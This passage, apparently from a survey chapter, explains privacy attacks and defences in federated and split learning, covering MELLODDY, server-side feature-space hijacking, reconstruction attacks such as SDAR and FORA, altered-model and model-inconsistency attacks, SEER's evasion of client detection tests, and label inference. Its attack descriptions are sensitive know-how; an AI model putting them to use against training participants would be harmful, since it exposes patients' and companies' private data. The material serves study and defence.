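In drug discovery, even the inputs can be trade secrets. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a three-year European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how molecules behave. The companies had run more than 40,000 laboratory tests (assays) on about 20 million compounds. They treated the results as trade secrets because they hadn't yet patented most of them.

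Each input was a fingerprint, a list of numbers recording which small chemical structures a molecule contains. The labels were assay results, such as whether the molecule was active against a particular protein. The companies removed the names of the assays and their targets before training, so each assay appeared on the platform only as a column number.

They divided the network into a shared part, the trunk, and a private output layer for each company, the head. In its simplest form, the model is

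$$h = f(W_0 x), \qquad \hat{y}_n = W_n h$$

Here $x$ is the fingerprint and $f$ is a simple function applied to each number. All the companies share the trunk weights $W_0$, while only company $n$ has the head weights $W_n$ and the predictions $\hat{y}_n$ for its own assays. A training round went like this:

1. Each company ran a batch of its molecules through the trunk and its own head, and computed the gradients.
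2. It updated its head privately.
3. It masked its trunk gradient and sent it to a central server.
4. The server added up the ten masked gradients and returned the total.
5. The companies unmasked the total and updated their copies of the trunk.

Ordinary secure aggregation would have shown the server the total. MELLODDY prevented this with an extra mask that the companies shared and the server didn't know. In the earlier example with updates of 4, 7 and 1, the server learned that they added up to 12. If each participant also adds a secret 30, the server gets 102, which wraps round to 2. The participants then subtract 90 from 2, which wraps round to 12.

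The extra protection was important because an attacker who saw a single company's trunk gradient could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. Oldenhof and colleagues put this leak in the most serious category, since it could expose the company's business strategy. Learning that a competitor has tested one particular compound could be enough to do that. The linear-layer formula may help explain the leak, because a gradient for $W_0$ contains the fingerprints multiplied by other numbers.

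Even with secure aggregation, a company could test the total and learn that someone had used a compound, but not who. If one company left, the others could compare the results before and after and attribute the difference to it. MELLODDY therefore required all ten companies to take part in every round, and Oldenhof and colleagues suggested a legal rule that companies could join or leave only in groups. Differential privacy would have given a formal guarantee, but the researchers judged the loss of accuracy unacceptable.

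The companies assumed that everyone would follow the protocol, because they had audited the code and because a company that sabotaged training would also damage its own model. An outside firm checked the platform, and at least three companies had to review every later change to the code.

MELLODDY hid the compounds, the assay results, the heads and the link between a compound and a company. It did not hide the companies' names or the training algorithms, and the partners could all see the trunk. The benefits were modest: the joint model typically closed about 4% of the gap between one company's own model and a perfect one when classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% when estimating how active they were. It scored 10% higher on a measure of how confidently it could handle new kinds of molecule. Computing in the third year cost about $1.19 million, which is small compared with the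 billions it costs to develop a drug.

Hiding the assays may have limited the gains, because the companies couldn't combine similar tests. Oldenhof and colleagues describe an option for companies to share a head for tests that aren't secret, such as standard safety tests that outside laboratories sell to everyone.

Drug companies have since tried different arrangements. In 2025, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda took part in a federated project run by the software company Apheris. They wanted to use their unpublished structures to improve OpenFold3, which predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together. The structures stay private, but OpenFold3 is open source, so its architecture was public from the start. Eli Lilly's TuneLab, also launched in 2025, is closer to the example of the hospitals and the software company. Lilly gives smaller biotechnology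 firms access to models trained on its own research data, and they contribute to further training in return. Both sides keep their raw data private, but Lilly's models are also valuable property.

### Why no ranking holds everywhere

The three cases produce different rankings. A group could still rank the assets for its own project, but an attacker may be able to infer one asset from another. If the scans leak, hiding the labels achieves little, because a doctor or a model can identify a diagnosis from a scan. Someone who knows that a record came from a cancer clinic can guess the label. On this argument, the least protected asset sets the level of protection for all of them.

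Combining two harmless-looking facts can also expose sensitive information. In an example from the EDPB, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal document gives the total for five of them as €480,000. Neither figure reveals anyone's salary, but subtracting one from the other gives the sixth engineer's salary, €70,000. The Board therefore recommends repeating the whole assessment whenever someone could link one dataset to another.

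The argument is right about the danger but goes too far in treating every asset as equally revealing. If $X$ is a scan and $Y$ a yes-or-no diagnosis, the information they share can't exceed the information in the diagnosis:

$$I(X;Y) \le H(Y) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

A leaked yes-or-no diagnosis reveals at most one bit about the scan on average, while a leaked scan may reveal the whole diagnosis. A hospital that wants to hide its diagnoses therefore usually has to hide its scans too, but it can release some diagnoses if it only wants to hide the scans.

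MELLODDY's risk analysis avoided the problem by rating risks instead of assets. Each risk was defined by who might learn what, for example that company A might learn from company B's update that B had tested a certain compound. Oldenhof and colleagues then considered how much harm the leak would do, how difficult the attack was and how likely it was to succeed. Revealing the same compound could therefore be a severe risk if an attacker could link it to B, but an acceptable one if the attacker could tell only that one of the ten companies had tested it.

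## Does hiding the model protect the inputs or expose them?

Hiding a model's layers protects the company's property, and Vepakomma and colleagues argued in 2018 that it also protects patients. They reasoned that smashed data are hard to turn back into records without the weights that produced them. Many networks also use ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, so someone who sees a zero can't tell which number it replaced.

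Hiding the model can give the inputs some protection. Suppose hospital A's part of the network is a single weight, which it multiplies by a patient's measurement, and the company receives the result, 12. If the company doesn't know the weight, it can't tell whether the measurement was, for example, 6 with a weight of 2 or 4 with a weight of 3.

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, dismissed this as "security through obscurity", meaning a defence that relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. Their main objection is that the server controls what the hospital's layers learn. The hospital updates its weights using the gradients the server sends, so a malicious server can steer those weights towards values that suit it.

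### Feature-space hijacking

Pasquini's group called their attack feature-space hijacking. To carry it out, the company needs public images of the same general kind as the hospital's, such as chest scans. It doesn't need to know the architecture of the hospital's layers or what the model is for.

1. The company trains two networks on the public scans. A pilot network turns each scan into a list of numbers as long as the smashed data, and an inverse network turns the list back into the scan.
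2. Hospital A sends smashed data for its private scans as usual.
3. The company trains a third network, the discriminator, to tell A's smashed data from the pilot's output.
4. The company ignores the agreed objective, predicting the diagnosis. It sends A a gradient that will make A's smashed data harder to tell from the pilot's output.
5. A updates its layers. After many batches, they produce numbers in the pilot's format.
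6. The company feeds A's smashed data to the inverse network and gets approximate copies of the scans.

The loss behind the gradient in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \log\bigl(1 - D(f(x))\bigr)$$

where $f$ stands for A's layers and $D$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the numbers came from the pilot. If $D$ is 0.1, the loss is $\log 0.9$, or about $-0.11$. If A's layers have changed enough to raise $D$ to 0.9, it is $\log 0.1$, or about $-2.30$. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes A's layers towards the pilot's format. The diagnosis doesn't appear in the formula.

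In the tests, the attack recovered handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing within about 1,000 training steps, and faces within about 3,000. The public images didn't have to match the private ones closely. The attack could recover a digit that was missing from the public data, and faces from one collection when the server had only another collection. The server can also replace the inverse network with a classifier for one attribute. Such a classifier identified the sex of the person in a photo with more than 90% accuracy.

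Keeping the labels at the hospital, as in U-shaped split learning, doesn't prevent the attack, because the company can send made-up numbers to the hospital's final layers and ignore the gradient that comes back. The hospital could add a penalty to the loss for smashed data that correlate with the scans, but the company can outweigh this penalty by scaling up its own loss. In one test, multiplying it by 25 was enough.

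The hospital can't detect the switch because it never sees the company's layers. It could ask the company to run test scans through the full model, but the company could secretly train an honest model on the same smashed data and use that for the test. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) point out in *SplitGuard* that a federated client doesn't have this problem, because it has the whole model and can measure accuracy itself.

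### Catching a hijack with false labels

SplitGuard lets split-learning clients check indirectly whether the server is training the agreed model. The hospital occasionally sends a batch with random labels. These should produce larger gradients, pointing in a different direction from those of correctly labeled batches, if the company is training a diagnostic model, but the labels make no difference if it is hijacking the hospital's layers.

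The hospital sorts the gradients it receives into a fake set $F$ and a regular set $R$, and splits $R$ at random into $R_1$ and $R_2$. It then computes

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\,d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\,d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2)}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between two sets of gradients, in radians, and $d$ is the difference in their average length. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the fake and regular gradients are 80 degrees apart and differ in length by 3, while the two regular halves are 20 degrees apart and differ by 0.5. Then $S$ is about 1.15. Under a hijack, both comparisons would give roughly 20 degrees and 0.5, so $S$ would be about zero. SplitGuard converts $S$ to a score between 0 and 1, which here would be above 0.99 for the honest server and 0.5 for the hijacker. The researchers used 0.9 as the threshold.

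Each of the several rules tested for raising the alarm caught all 100 hijacks on every dataset. The table compares a fast rule, which uses only the latest score, with a voting rule, which averages the scores in groups of five and takes the majority result.

| | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rule: false alarms | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% |
| Fast rule: share of first pass through the data before the alarm | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% | 12% |
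| Voting rule: false alarms | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Voting rule: share of first pass before the alarm | 55% | 55% | 70% | 65% |

When the fast rule detected the attack, the attacking server had recovered little more than noise. The voting rule took longer, but the server's reconstructions of the CIFAR photographs still lacked their distinguishing features. Mixing the real objective with the malicious one did not help the server avoid detection.

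False alarms are most common when the model learns slowly, because random labels then make less difference. The CIFAR-100 model was only about 36% accurate after three passes, and a difficult diagnostic task might also cause false alarms. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) still lists the lack of robust ways to verify training among split learning's weaknesses.

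### Attacks that follow the protocol

SplitGuard can't detect a server that trains honestly while studying the smashed data. The 2018 argument is more likely to hold against such a server, because the server no longer controls the hospital's weights.

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) assumes a server that knows the architecture of the client's layers but has no similar data. The server starts with random guesses for the weights and the image, then alternates between adjusting the image and adjusting the weights to bring the output closer to the smashed data. When the client had a single layer, the model classified 97.5% of handwritten digits correctly with the server's copy of that layer, compared with 98% with the original.

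Later researchers found that UnSplit recovered almost nothing recognisable on larger networks. Many combinations of weights and images produce the same output, so UnSplit cannot determine which combination is the real one.

Data similar to the client's reduce this ambiguity by showing the server what real inputs look like. PCAT (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses such data to train a substitute for the client's layers. The substitute has to work with the server's own layers, which adapted to the format of the client's outputs during training. The server then trains a decoder to turn the substitute's outputs back into images, and applies it to the client's smashed data.

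Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* that PCAT's decoder worked well on the server's images but poorly on the client's. Their attack, SDAR, adds two discriminators, one to make the substitute's outputs resemble the client's smashed data and one to make the decoded images look realistic. SDAR makes the server's network imitate the client's layers, the reverse of hijacking, and the client receives the correct gradients throughout.

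Zhu and colleagues tested how much knowing the architecture helps the server. The client held 15 of the network's 20 layers, and the images were small photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Typical pixel error, architecture known | Typical pixel error, architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SDAR | 15% | 16% |
| PCAT | 24% | 23% |

Hiding the architecture made very little difference to the errors, which are given as shares of the full brightness range. SDAR also worked when the server had only a twentieth as many images as the client, with an error of about 17%. In the U-shaped version, it also inferred about 98% of the hidden labels.

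The server had a favourable starting point, though. Its images were labelled and came from the same dataset as the client's. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes FORA, which needs only unlabelled images from a related source. It trains a substitute by matching the overall pattern of the client's smashed data, without using the server's layers at all. The paper measures success with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. With an early cut, the results were:

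| Private images | UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

PCAT did worse even though the researchers gave it 5% of the private photographs and 10% of the private faces. FORA had no access to the client's architecture, and three different designs for the substitute gave similar results. The choice of public images mattered much more. When they came from the same collection as the private faces, FORA's score rose from 0.48 to 0.78. At the deepest cut on CIFAR-10, however, FORA scored only 0.03.

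A hospital that hides its layers from the company therefore relies mainly on the company's lack of similar images. This protection is weak for common chest scans, because large public collections exist, but it may be stronger for a rare disease.

The hospital could instead send less information. *LightSplit* multiplies the smashed data by a fixed random matrix that can compress 4,096 numbers into 128. Many different originals produce the same 128 numbers, so even someone who knows the matrix can't simply reverse the compression. The paper reports that this made state-of-the-art attacks up to seven times less effective while keeping 97.3% of the original accuracy. The paper offers no formal guarantee, and warns that an attacker who knows what realistic inputs look like may need surprisingly few numbers to recover an input.

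### Altered models in federated learning

Federated clients can inspect the model, but the server chooses which model to send and can design one that makes the clients' data easier to recover from their updates.

Hospital B's earlier batch had two patients, with measurements $(2, 5)$ and $(4, 1)$, and the total gradient mixed their records together. Suppose the company gives the linear layer two outputs, each followed by ReLU, and sets the weights so that both outputs depend only on the first measurement. The first output is active when that measurement is above 1, and the second when it is above 3. Suppose also that each patient's record produces the same error signal at every active output, $-0.9$ for the first patient and $0.3$ for the second.

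| | Active for | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | Both patients | $(-0.6, -4.2)$ | $-0.6$ |
| Second output | Second patient only | $(1.2, 0.3)$ | $0.3$ |
| Difference | First patient only | $(-1.8, -4.5)$ | $-0.9$ |

Dividing the second row gives $(4, 1)$ and dividing the third gives $(2, 5)$. With enough thresholds, the company can separate a large batch in the same way.

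This requires a fully connected layer at the start of the network, which image networks usually lack. Some attacks insert one. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that standard software blocks this by default, because it either raises an error or ignores weights for a layer that the client's model doesn't have. Other attacks alter the convolutional layers so that they pass the image through unchanged. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) notes that this alters about 98% of the weights in ResNet-18, a common image network, a change that a client can easily spot.

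Tabular records don't need convolutional layers, so they are more exposed. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) attack them by altering only the weights. The server moves the thresholds from round to round until one record lies between two of them, and an algebraic test confirms that there is exactly one. The test matters because a wrong reconstruction of age and income can look as plausible as a right one. The method recovered exact records from large batches, but it assumes clients take one training step per round and never check the model. It gives many outputs identical weights with different biases, a pattern a client could probably notice.

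### What clients can detect

Another group of attacks suppresses the gradients of all but one record in a batch. To detect this, Garov and colleagues propose that the client divide the length of the largest single-record gradient in each layer by the sum of the others' lengths. If four records have gradients of length 5, 4, 6 and 5, the ratio is $6/14$, or 0.43. If the altered model shrinks all but the largest to 0.01, the ratio rises to 200. In their experiments, every successful attack of this kind produced an unusually high ratio.

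Garov and colleagues then built SEER, an attack designed to evade the test. SEER trains the shared model together with a secret decoder on the server. The server picks a property such as "the darkest image in the batch", and the decoder learns to remove everything else from the gradient and reconstruct that image. SEER recovered images from batches of up to 512, and the test couldn't distinguish its models from ordinary ones. It also works under secure aggregation, but the chance that exactly one image has the chosen property then drops from over 90% to about 37%.

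Wang and Li argue that SEER depends on conditions that are uncommon in practice. It requires batch normalisation, a step that adjusts each record's numbers using the rest of the batch, and many federated systems avoid this step because it makes training unstable. It also requires clients to take only one training step per round. Wang and Li conclude that no attack of this kind can be both highly effective and well hidden in realistic conditions. They also found a gap in Garov and colleagues' test. It gave values close to zero for an attack that inserts an extra layer, because that attack separates many records at once instead of favouring one.

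Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined SEER and three other attacks that previous studies had largely left untested. One of them lets the server describe in words the kind of image it wants to steal. They found that clients could detect all four attacks by checking for improbable patterns in the weights and unusual changes in the loss and gradients. For comparison, the client has to keep its own trained model from the last round it joined. This is easy for a hospital that takes part in every round, but a phone that joins only a few times would have an old copy.

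These results favour letting clients see the model, but they don't show that clients will catch a server that knows about their checks. SEER was a response to an earlier check, and an attacker could train a model to pass the newer ones.

### Sending each client a different model

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can bypass secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography.

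Suppose the updates of hospitals A, B and C are again 4, 7 and 1, and the company wants B's. It sends B the normal model and sends A and C models that produce updates of zero. It can do this by setting the biases in a ReLU layer so low that the layer outputs zero for every record, which stops the gradient from passing through. The masks still cancel, and the total is $0 + 7 + 0$, which is B's update. The attack works with any number of clients.

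A subtler version alters only a few weights, perhaps two out of millions. In the target's model, those weights receive a non-zero gradient only if the batch contains something the server is looking for, such as a particular record. In the other clients' models, the gradient for those weights is always zero, so the total reveals whether the target's batch contains it.

Clients might spot altered models by inspecting the weights, but they can also check that everyone has the same model. *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, describes a defence in which each client generates its masks using a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model it received. A's and B's masks cancel as before only if both have the same model. Otherwise, A might add 20 while B subtracts 63, making the total useless. The defence adds no overhead, but it doesn't help if the server sends everyone the same altered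 model, as SEER can.

This defence conflicts with FedQSN, one method of protecting the company's property. FedQSN gives each hospital a differently damaged copy of the model in every round, so the hashes would never match and the masks would never cancel. The hospitals could not easily tell whether their copies differed to prevent theft or to expose one hospital's update.

### When another client is the attacker

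So far the attacker has been the server. When the attacker is another client, giving every client the weights can make the attack possible. The November 2026 attack that recovered other clients' text exactly is the clearest case, because it compares the full model before and after a training round.

An older attack on federated learning, published by Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz in 2017, also uses the shared model. A malicious client trains a generator to produce images that the model confidently assigns to a class held by another client. It also contributes some of these images under a false label, which leads the honest clients' training to reveal more about the real class. The generator usually produces a typical example of the class rather than a particular record. But if each class is one person's face, that may be enough to recognise the person.

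Pasquini and colleagues adapted this attack to U-shaped split learning, in which the client doesn't have the server's layers. The attacking client sends generated images through those layers and needs the gradient that comes back. It multiplies its outgoing gradient by 0.00001 so that the server's weights barely change, then multiplies the returned gradient by 100,000 to restore its scale. With ten honest clients, the attacker produced recognisable digits and faces from the classes it targeted.

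Hiding part of the model therefore doesn't stop a client that can use the hidden part freely. The text-recovery attack, however, needs the weights themselves. If the model stays encrypted or inside an enclave, the attacking client has no weights to subtract.

### Hidden from whom?

Vepakomma and Pasquini both discuss secrecy between a client and a server. In split learning, each side hides its layers from the other. Hiding the hospital's layers from the company makes passive attacks by a curious server somewhat harder, especially if the company has no similar images. Hiding the company's layers from the hospital protects the company's property, but it also prevents the hospital from checking what its own layers are learning, which is its best way to notice a malicious server.

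The case for hiding the model from other clients is stronger. Hospital A can protect its own patients without hospital C having the weights, and some attacks are impossible if C doesn't have them. But any hospital could be a victim as well as an attacker. C's patients also need protection, and C can't check a model it can't see.

One option is to run the training in enclaves with a public log of the server's code. Hospitals that trust the hardware can then check the training objective without holding the weights. Without such a system, a group of hospitals should let every member inspect the model if it mainly fears the server, or restrict access to the weights if its main concern is its own members.

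Several experiments would help to settle how much each kind of secrecy is worth:

- Run feature-space hijacking against two groups of clients, one that sees only gradients and one that also receives the server's layers. Set both groups' checks to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many scans the server recovers before the alarm. If the second group does no better than SplitGuard, hiding the server's layers costs the hospitals little.
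- Repeat SDAR with a server that has the client's actual weights. Zhu and colleagues varied only what the server knew about the architecture, so their comparison doesn't measure the value of keeping the weights secret. The server's images should come from a different hospital, since public images from the same source make the attack look easier.
- Run the text-recovery attack with full weights, with FedQSN's damaged copies and with no weights at all. The rounding in the damaged copies would probably defeat the attack's near-exact checks, so the test should include a method that tolerates noise, as TIGER does.
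- Give a malicious federated server the clients' detection code and let it train an altered model to pass. The useful measure is how much private data it can still recover, because a model that passes every check but reveals nothing is harmless.

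## Where to cut the network: inputs against labels

In split and vertical training, the parties must choose the layer at which one stops and the next takes over. Suppose hospital A has the scans and hospital C has the diagnoses. If A runs only a few layers, the smashed data it sends are still close to the scans, and C may be able to reconstruct the scans. If A runs most of the network, its layers learn to separate sick patients from healthy ones, and A may be able to work out C's diagnoses.

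### One network, three cuts

In *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones on small medical images, including CT slices of 28 by 28 pixels. They cut the network after layer 2. The table compares that cut with two possible later ones for a greyscale slice, which has 784 pixels.

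| Cut after | Numbers A sends per scan | Share of the weights A trains |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 2,304 | 1% |
| Layer 4 | 4,096 | 21% |
| Layer 6 | 128 | 92% |

After layer 2, A has picked out little more than edges and simple textures. C receives about three times as many numbers as the scan has pixels, and with a collection of similar scans it could probably make a close copy. A's layers reveal little about diagnoses, because edges look much the same in sick and healthy patients. But C still returns a gradient for every scan, and gradients can reveal labels wherever the network is cut. Liu and Lyu cut the network right after the input and still recovered 96% of the labels on cancer images and 75% on CIFAR-10, though only 22% on CIFAR-100.

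After layer 4, A's layers respond to larger shapes, and their outputs start to group by diagnosis. C sees the scan less directly but still well. When the client ran nine layers of a 20-layer network, Zhu and colleagues reconstructed its images with a typical pixel error of 9%.

If the network is cut after layer 6, A does nearly all the computation. For model completion, it would need only two small layers of its own and a few known diagnoses. C receives only 128 numbers per scan, but the scan may still not be safe, since Zhu and colleagues' attack, SDAR, worked even when the client ran 15 of a network's 20 layers.

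Li, Yan and colleagues use the count of numbers sent as a rough measure of risk and expect this count to fall with depth. In their own network, however, it would rise from 2,304 at layer 2 to 4,096 at layer 4. A computes the 4,096 numbers entirely from the 2,304, so they can't contain any more information about the scan.

### Moving the cut towards the inputs

In March 2026, Yige Liu, Dexuan Xu and colleagues published *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, which argues for giving the label holder more of the network. They used five image datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, German traffic signs and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10). They divided the columns of each image among one to sixteen feature holders. Each feature holder ran its own layers, and the label holder ran the top network.

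They then estimated how many bits of information each layer's output gives about the labels (their mutual information). The estimates rose with depth, and the highest value in the top network was 13 to 307 times the highest in the feature holders' layers. The gap widened as they added feature holders. They call this "model compensation" because the top network does work that parties with only a few columns each can't do.

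Yige Liu and colleagues concluded that the feature holders' layers mainly learn features and hardly learn labels. On this view, attacks on those layers succeed because images with the same label already look alike. Most 3s resemble each other, for example, so grouping similar images also groups them by label.

To test this, they kept the images and changed the labels, for example by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, with cats and dogs as "pet", and relabelling the digits as odd or even. The joint models stayed about as accurate, but the reported attack scores fell sharply. The model completion attack's score dropped from 93.9% on the ten digits to 18.7% on odd or even.

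Most of that drop comes from the scoring. Guessing is right 10% of the time with ten classes and 50% with two, so they divided each attack's accuracy by the guessing rate for the new task and multiplied by the rate for the old one. On this scale, a perfect attack on odd or even scores only

$$\frac{100\%}{50\%} \times 10\% = 20\%$$

A score of 18.7% therefore means that the attacker got about 93% of the labels right, almost the same as before. Clustering accuracy also barely changed, at 85% compared with 86% on the ten digits. On the five merged photo classes, model completion was 47% accurate, against 20% for guessing. That is 34% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, up from 22% on the original classes.

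The results on house numbers support the argument better. Clustering accuracy fell from 20.5% to just under 10% on two of the new tasks, slightly worse than guessing. So clustering can fail when images don't resemble their labels, but the test doesn't show that label attacks generally fail.

The proposed defence keeps the same number of layers and moves the cut towards the inputs. The table gives the percentage of labels each attack recovered with one feature holder. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time for traffic signs, which have 43 classes, and 10% of the time for the other datasets.

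| Dataset | Clustering, latest cut | Clustering, three layers earlier | Completion, latest cut | Completion, three layers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.7 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 18.7 | 43.2 | 29.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3 | 13.8 | 52.8 | 26.5 |
| House numbers | 73.0 | 20.5 | 83.9 | 64.5 |
| Traffic signs | 55.5 | 36.3 | 79.8 | 64.7 |

Moving the cut by three layers brought only the clustering attack on CINIC-10 close to random guessing, although Yige Liu and colleagues say it reduces the attacks to that level. Model completion still identified 65% of the traffic signs, compared with about 73% for the joint model itself.

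Cutting the network earlier weakened every attack in the table and changed the joint model's accuracy by less than three percentage points, usually improving it. It also made five other defences more effective, but it doesn't stop attackers who read labels from the signs of the final gradients. The group also tried clustering gradients, which worked badly even on handwritten digits, where Liu and Lyu had recovered 99.9% of the labels with the earliest possible cut. It is unclear why the two studies disagree.

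### What an earlier cut does to the scans

Yige Liu and colleagues didn't measure input reconstruction. They acknowledge that an earlier cut keeps more of the raw features in what each party sends, advise against cutting too early, and leave the trade-off to future work.

Other studies suggest that an earlier cut makes the feature holder's inputs substantially easier to reconstruct. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the typical errors of both SDAR and PCAT fell by more than a third when the cut moved from layer 15 to layer 9. FORA also did well at an early cut, though it recovered almost nothing at its deepest cut on CIFAR-10.

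A late cut doesn't guarantee safety either. When Zhu and colleagues gave the client every convolutional layer and left the server with 650 weights, SDAR's reconstructions were still improving as training went on. Wider layers, which send more numbers about each image, also made reconstruction easier.

Better protection for C's diagnoses therefore leaves A's patients' scans more exposed. None of these studies ran strong label attacks and strong reconstruction attacks on the same network at the same series of cuts, so it's hard to say how much protection A would lose for a given gain to C.

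### Does information about the label grow with depth?

Yige Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that each layer's output contains at least as much information about the label as the previous layer's. For a single feature holder, they describe the network as a chain in which each item depends only on the one before it:

$$X \to T_1 \to T_2 \to \dots \to T_n \to Y$$

Here $X$ is the scan, $T_j$ is the output of layer $j$ and $Y$ is the label. The proof works for this chain, but the chain treats the label as something the last layer produces. That is true of the model's prediction. The true diagnosis existed before training began, and the network computes its layers from the scan alone. For true labels the chain is

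$$Y \to X \to T_1 \to T_2 \to \dots \to T_n$$

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing data can't add information about whatever the data came from. Once the weights are fixed, it gives

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;T_1) \ge I(Y;T_2) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;T_n)$$

Information about the true label therefore stays the same or shrinks with depth, which is the opposite of the proof's conclusion. It can grow only where several feature holders' outputs are combined, since together they may contain more information about the label than any one of them does.

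The estimates probably rose because both estimators and attackers can extract information more easily when it is simply arranged. For example, an image might have two pixels, each either dark (0) or bright (1), and a label that is 1 if exactly one pixel is bright and 0 otherwise. All four possible images are equally likely. Layer 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and layer 2 adds them. An attacker knows the labels of $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and guesses that each of the other two images has the same label as the known image whose output is closer.

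| | Output for images (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Bits about the image | Bits about the label | Unknown labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Layer 1 | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,0) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Layer 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |

The output contains one bit about the label at every stage, but the attacker can use none of it at first and all of it by the end. Half of the information about the image is lost along the way. Li, Yan and colleagues repeat the common view that deeper layers contain less information about the input and more about the label. They are right about the input, but the information about the label only becomes easier to use.

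With an early cut, A therefore still has all the label information in its scans, but it lacks layers trained with C's labels to extract that information. If A knows enough diagnoses, it can train those layers itself.

### Keeping both ends at the hospital

The U-shaped arrangement helps when one hospital has both the scans and the diagnoses and wants to hide them from the company. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) explains that a client can run the first layers to protect its inputs, the last layers to protect its labels, or both. In the eight-layer network, the hospital might run layers 1 to 4 and layers 7 and 8, leaving 5 and 6 to the company.

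This needn't reduce accuracy, because the parties do the same calculations in different places. The hospital must compute more and exchange more messages, but it can move the early cut to protect its scans without giving the company its labels.

The company can still infer the labels. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the server recovered nearly all the hidden labels at every cut they tried, and its reconstructions of the inputs were about as good as when it had the labels. The server trained imitations of both of the client's ends of the network on similar photographs that it had labels for. It gave some of those photographs random labels to keep the imitations from memorising them. The attack did much worse without this step.

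The data-processing inequality helps explain why hiding the labels is so hard. The hospital's last layers make their prediction $\hat{Y}$ from what the company returns, and the company computes that from the smashed data $Z$. So

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;Z)$$

If the model predicts diagnoses well, the smashed data must contain enough information to predict them. A company with similar labelled scans can learn to extract that information. The U-shape also doesn't help A and C, because C already runs the last layers and A is the party C needs to guard against.

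### Adding noise at the cut

A could add random noise to its smashed data. Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024) tested this with five clients and handwritten digits in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*. At $\varepsilon = 2$, accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 73%, a large loss on such an easy task. When only one client added noise, its accuracy fell to 66%, because the server's layers had mostly learned from clean data. Training the server on extra noisy copies raised that client's accuracy to 73%.

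They also found that noise works better in deeper layers. For a similar loss of accuracy, noise in the second group of convolutional layers gave about twice as much protection against reconstruction as noise in the first. That favours a late cut, which protects C's labels less well.

The formal guarantee in this comparison is weaker than its $\varepsilon$ suggests. Pham and colleagues limited each number in a layer's output to between 0 and 1 and set the noise level as if a different image could change the whole output by at most 1, but it can change hundreds of those numbers at once. Zhu and colleagues argue that a true guarantee for each image would make the model useless, because the smashed data would have to look nearly the same for every input.

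C can add noise to the gradients it returns. Li, Sun and colleagues designed Marvell, which shapes this noise to make the gradients of two classes hard to tell apart. On skin images, it reduced an attacker's AUC from about 1 to about 0.5, which is the same as guessing, both at the cut and at the feature holder's first layer.

Another option is to train the network with a penalty for smashed data that correlate with the inputs. In Zhu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, a moderate penalty raised the typical reconstruction error from 15% to 20% and lowered training accuracy from 96% to 94%. Doubling the penalty raised the error only to 21% but cut training accuracy to 75%.

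### Sending a projection

*LightSplit*, which compresses smashed data with a fixed random matrix, gives more protection for the accuracy lost, at least on easy tasks. Compressing the data eightfold reduced the similarity of SDAR's reconstructions to the originals from 0.83 to 0.52, and compressing it 32-fold reduced it to about 0.35. Depending on the compression and the version of the method, models lost 0.5% to 1.8% of their accuracy on pictures of clothing, 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10 and 5% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

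Because some details of individual images survive the compression, the designers add an optional step called within-class compaction. The client adds a penalty to its loss that pulls the compressed data $\tilde{z}_i$ of each record towards the average $\mu_c$ for its class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_c \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{i \in S_c} \lVert \tilde{z}_i - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

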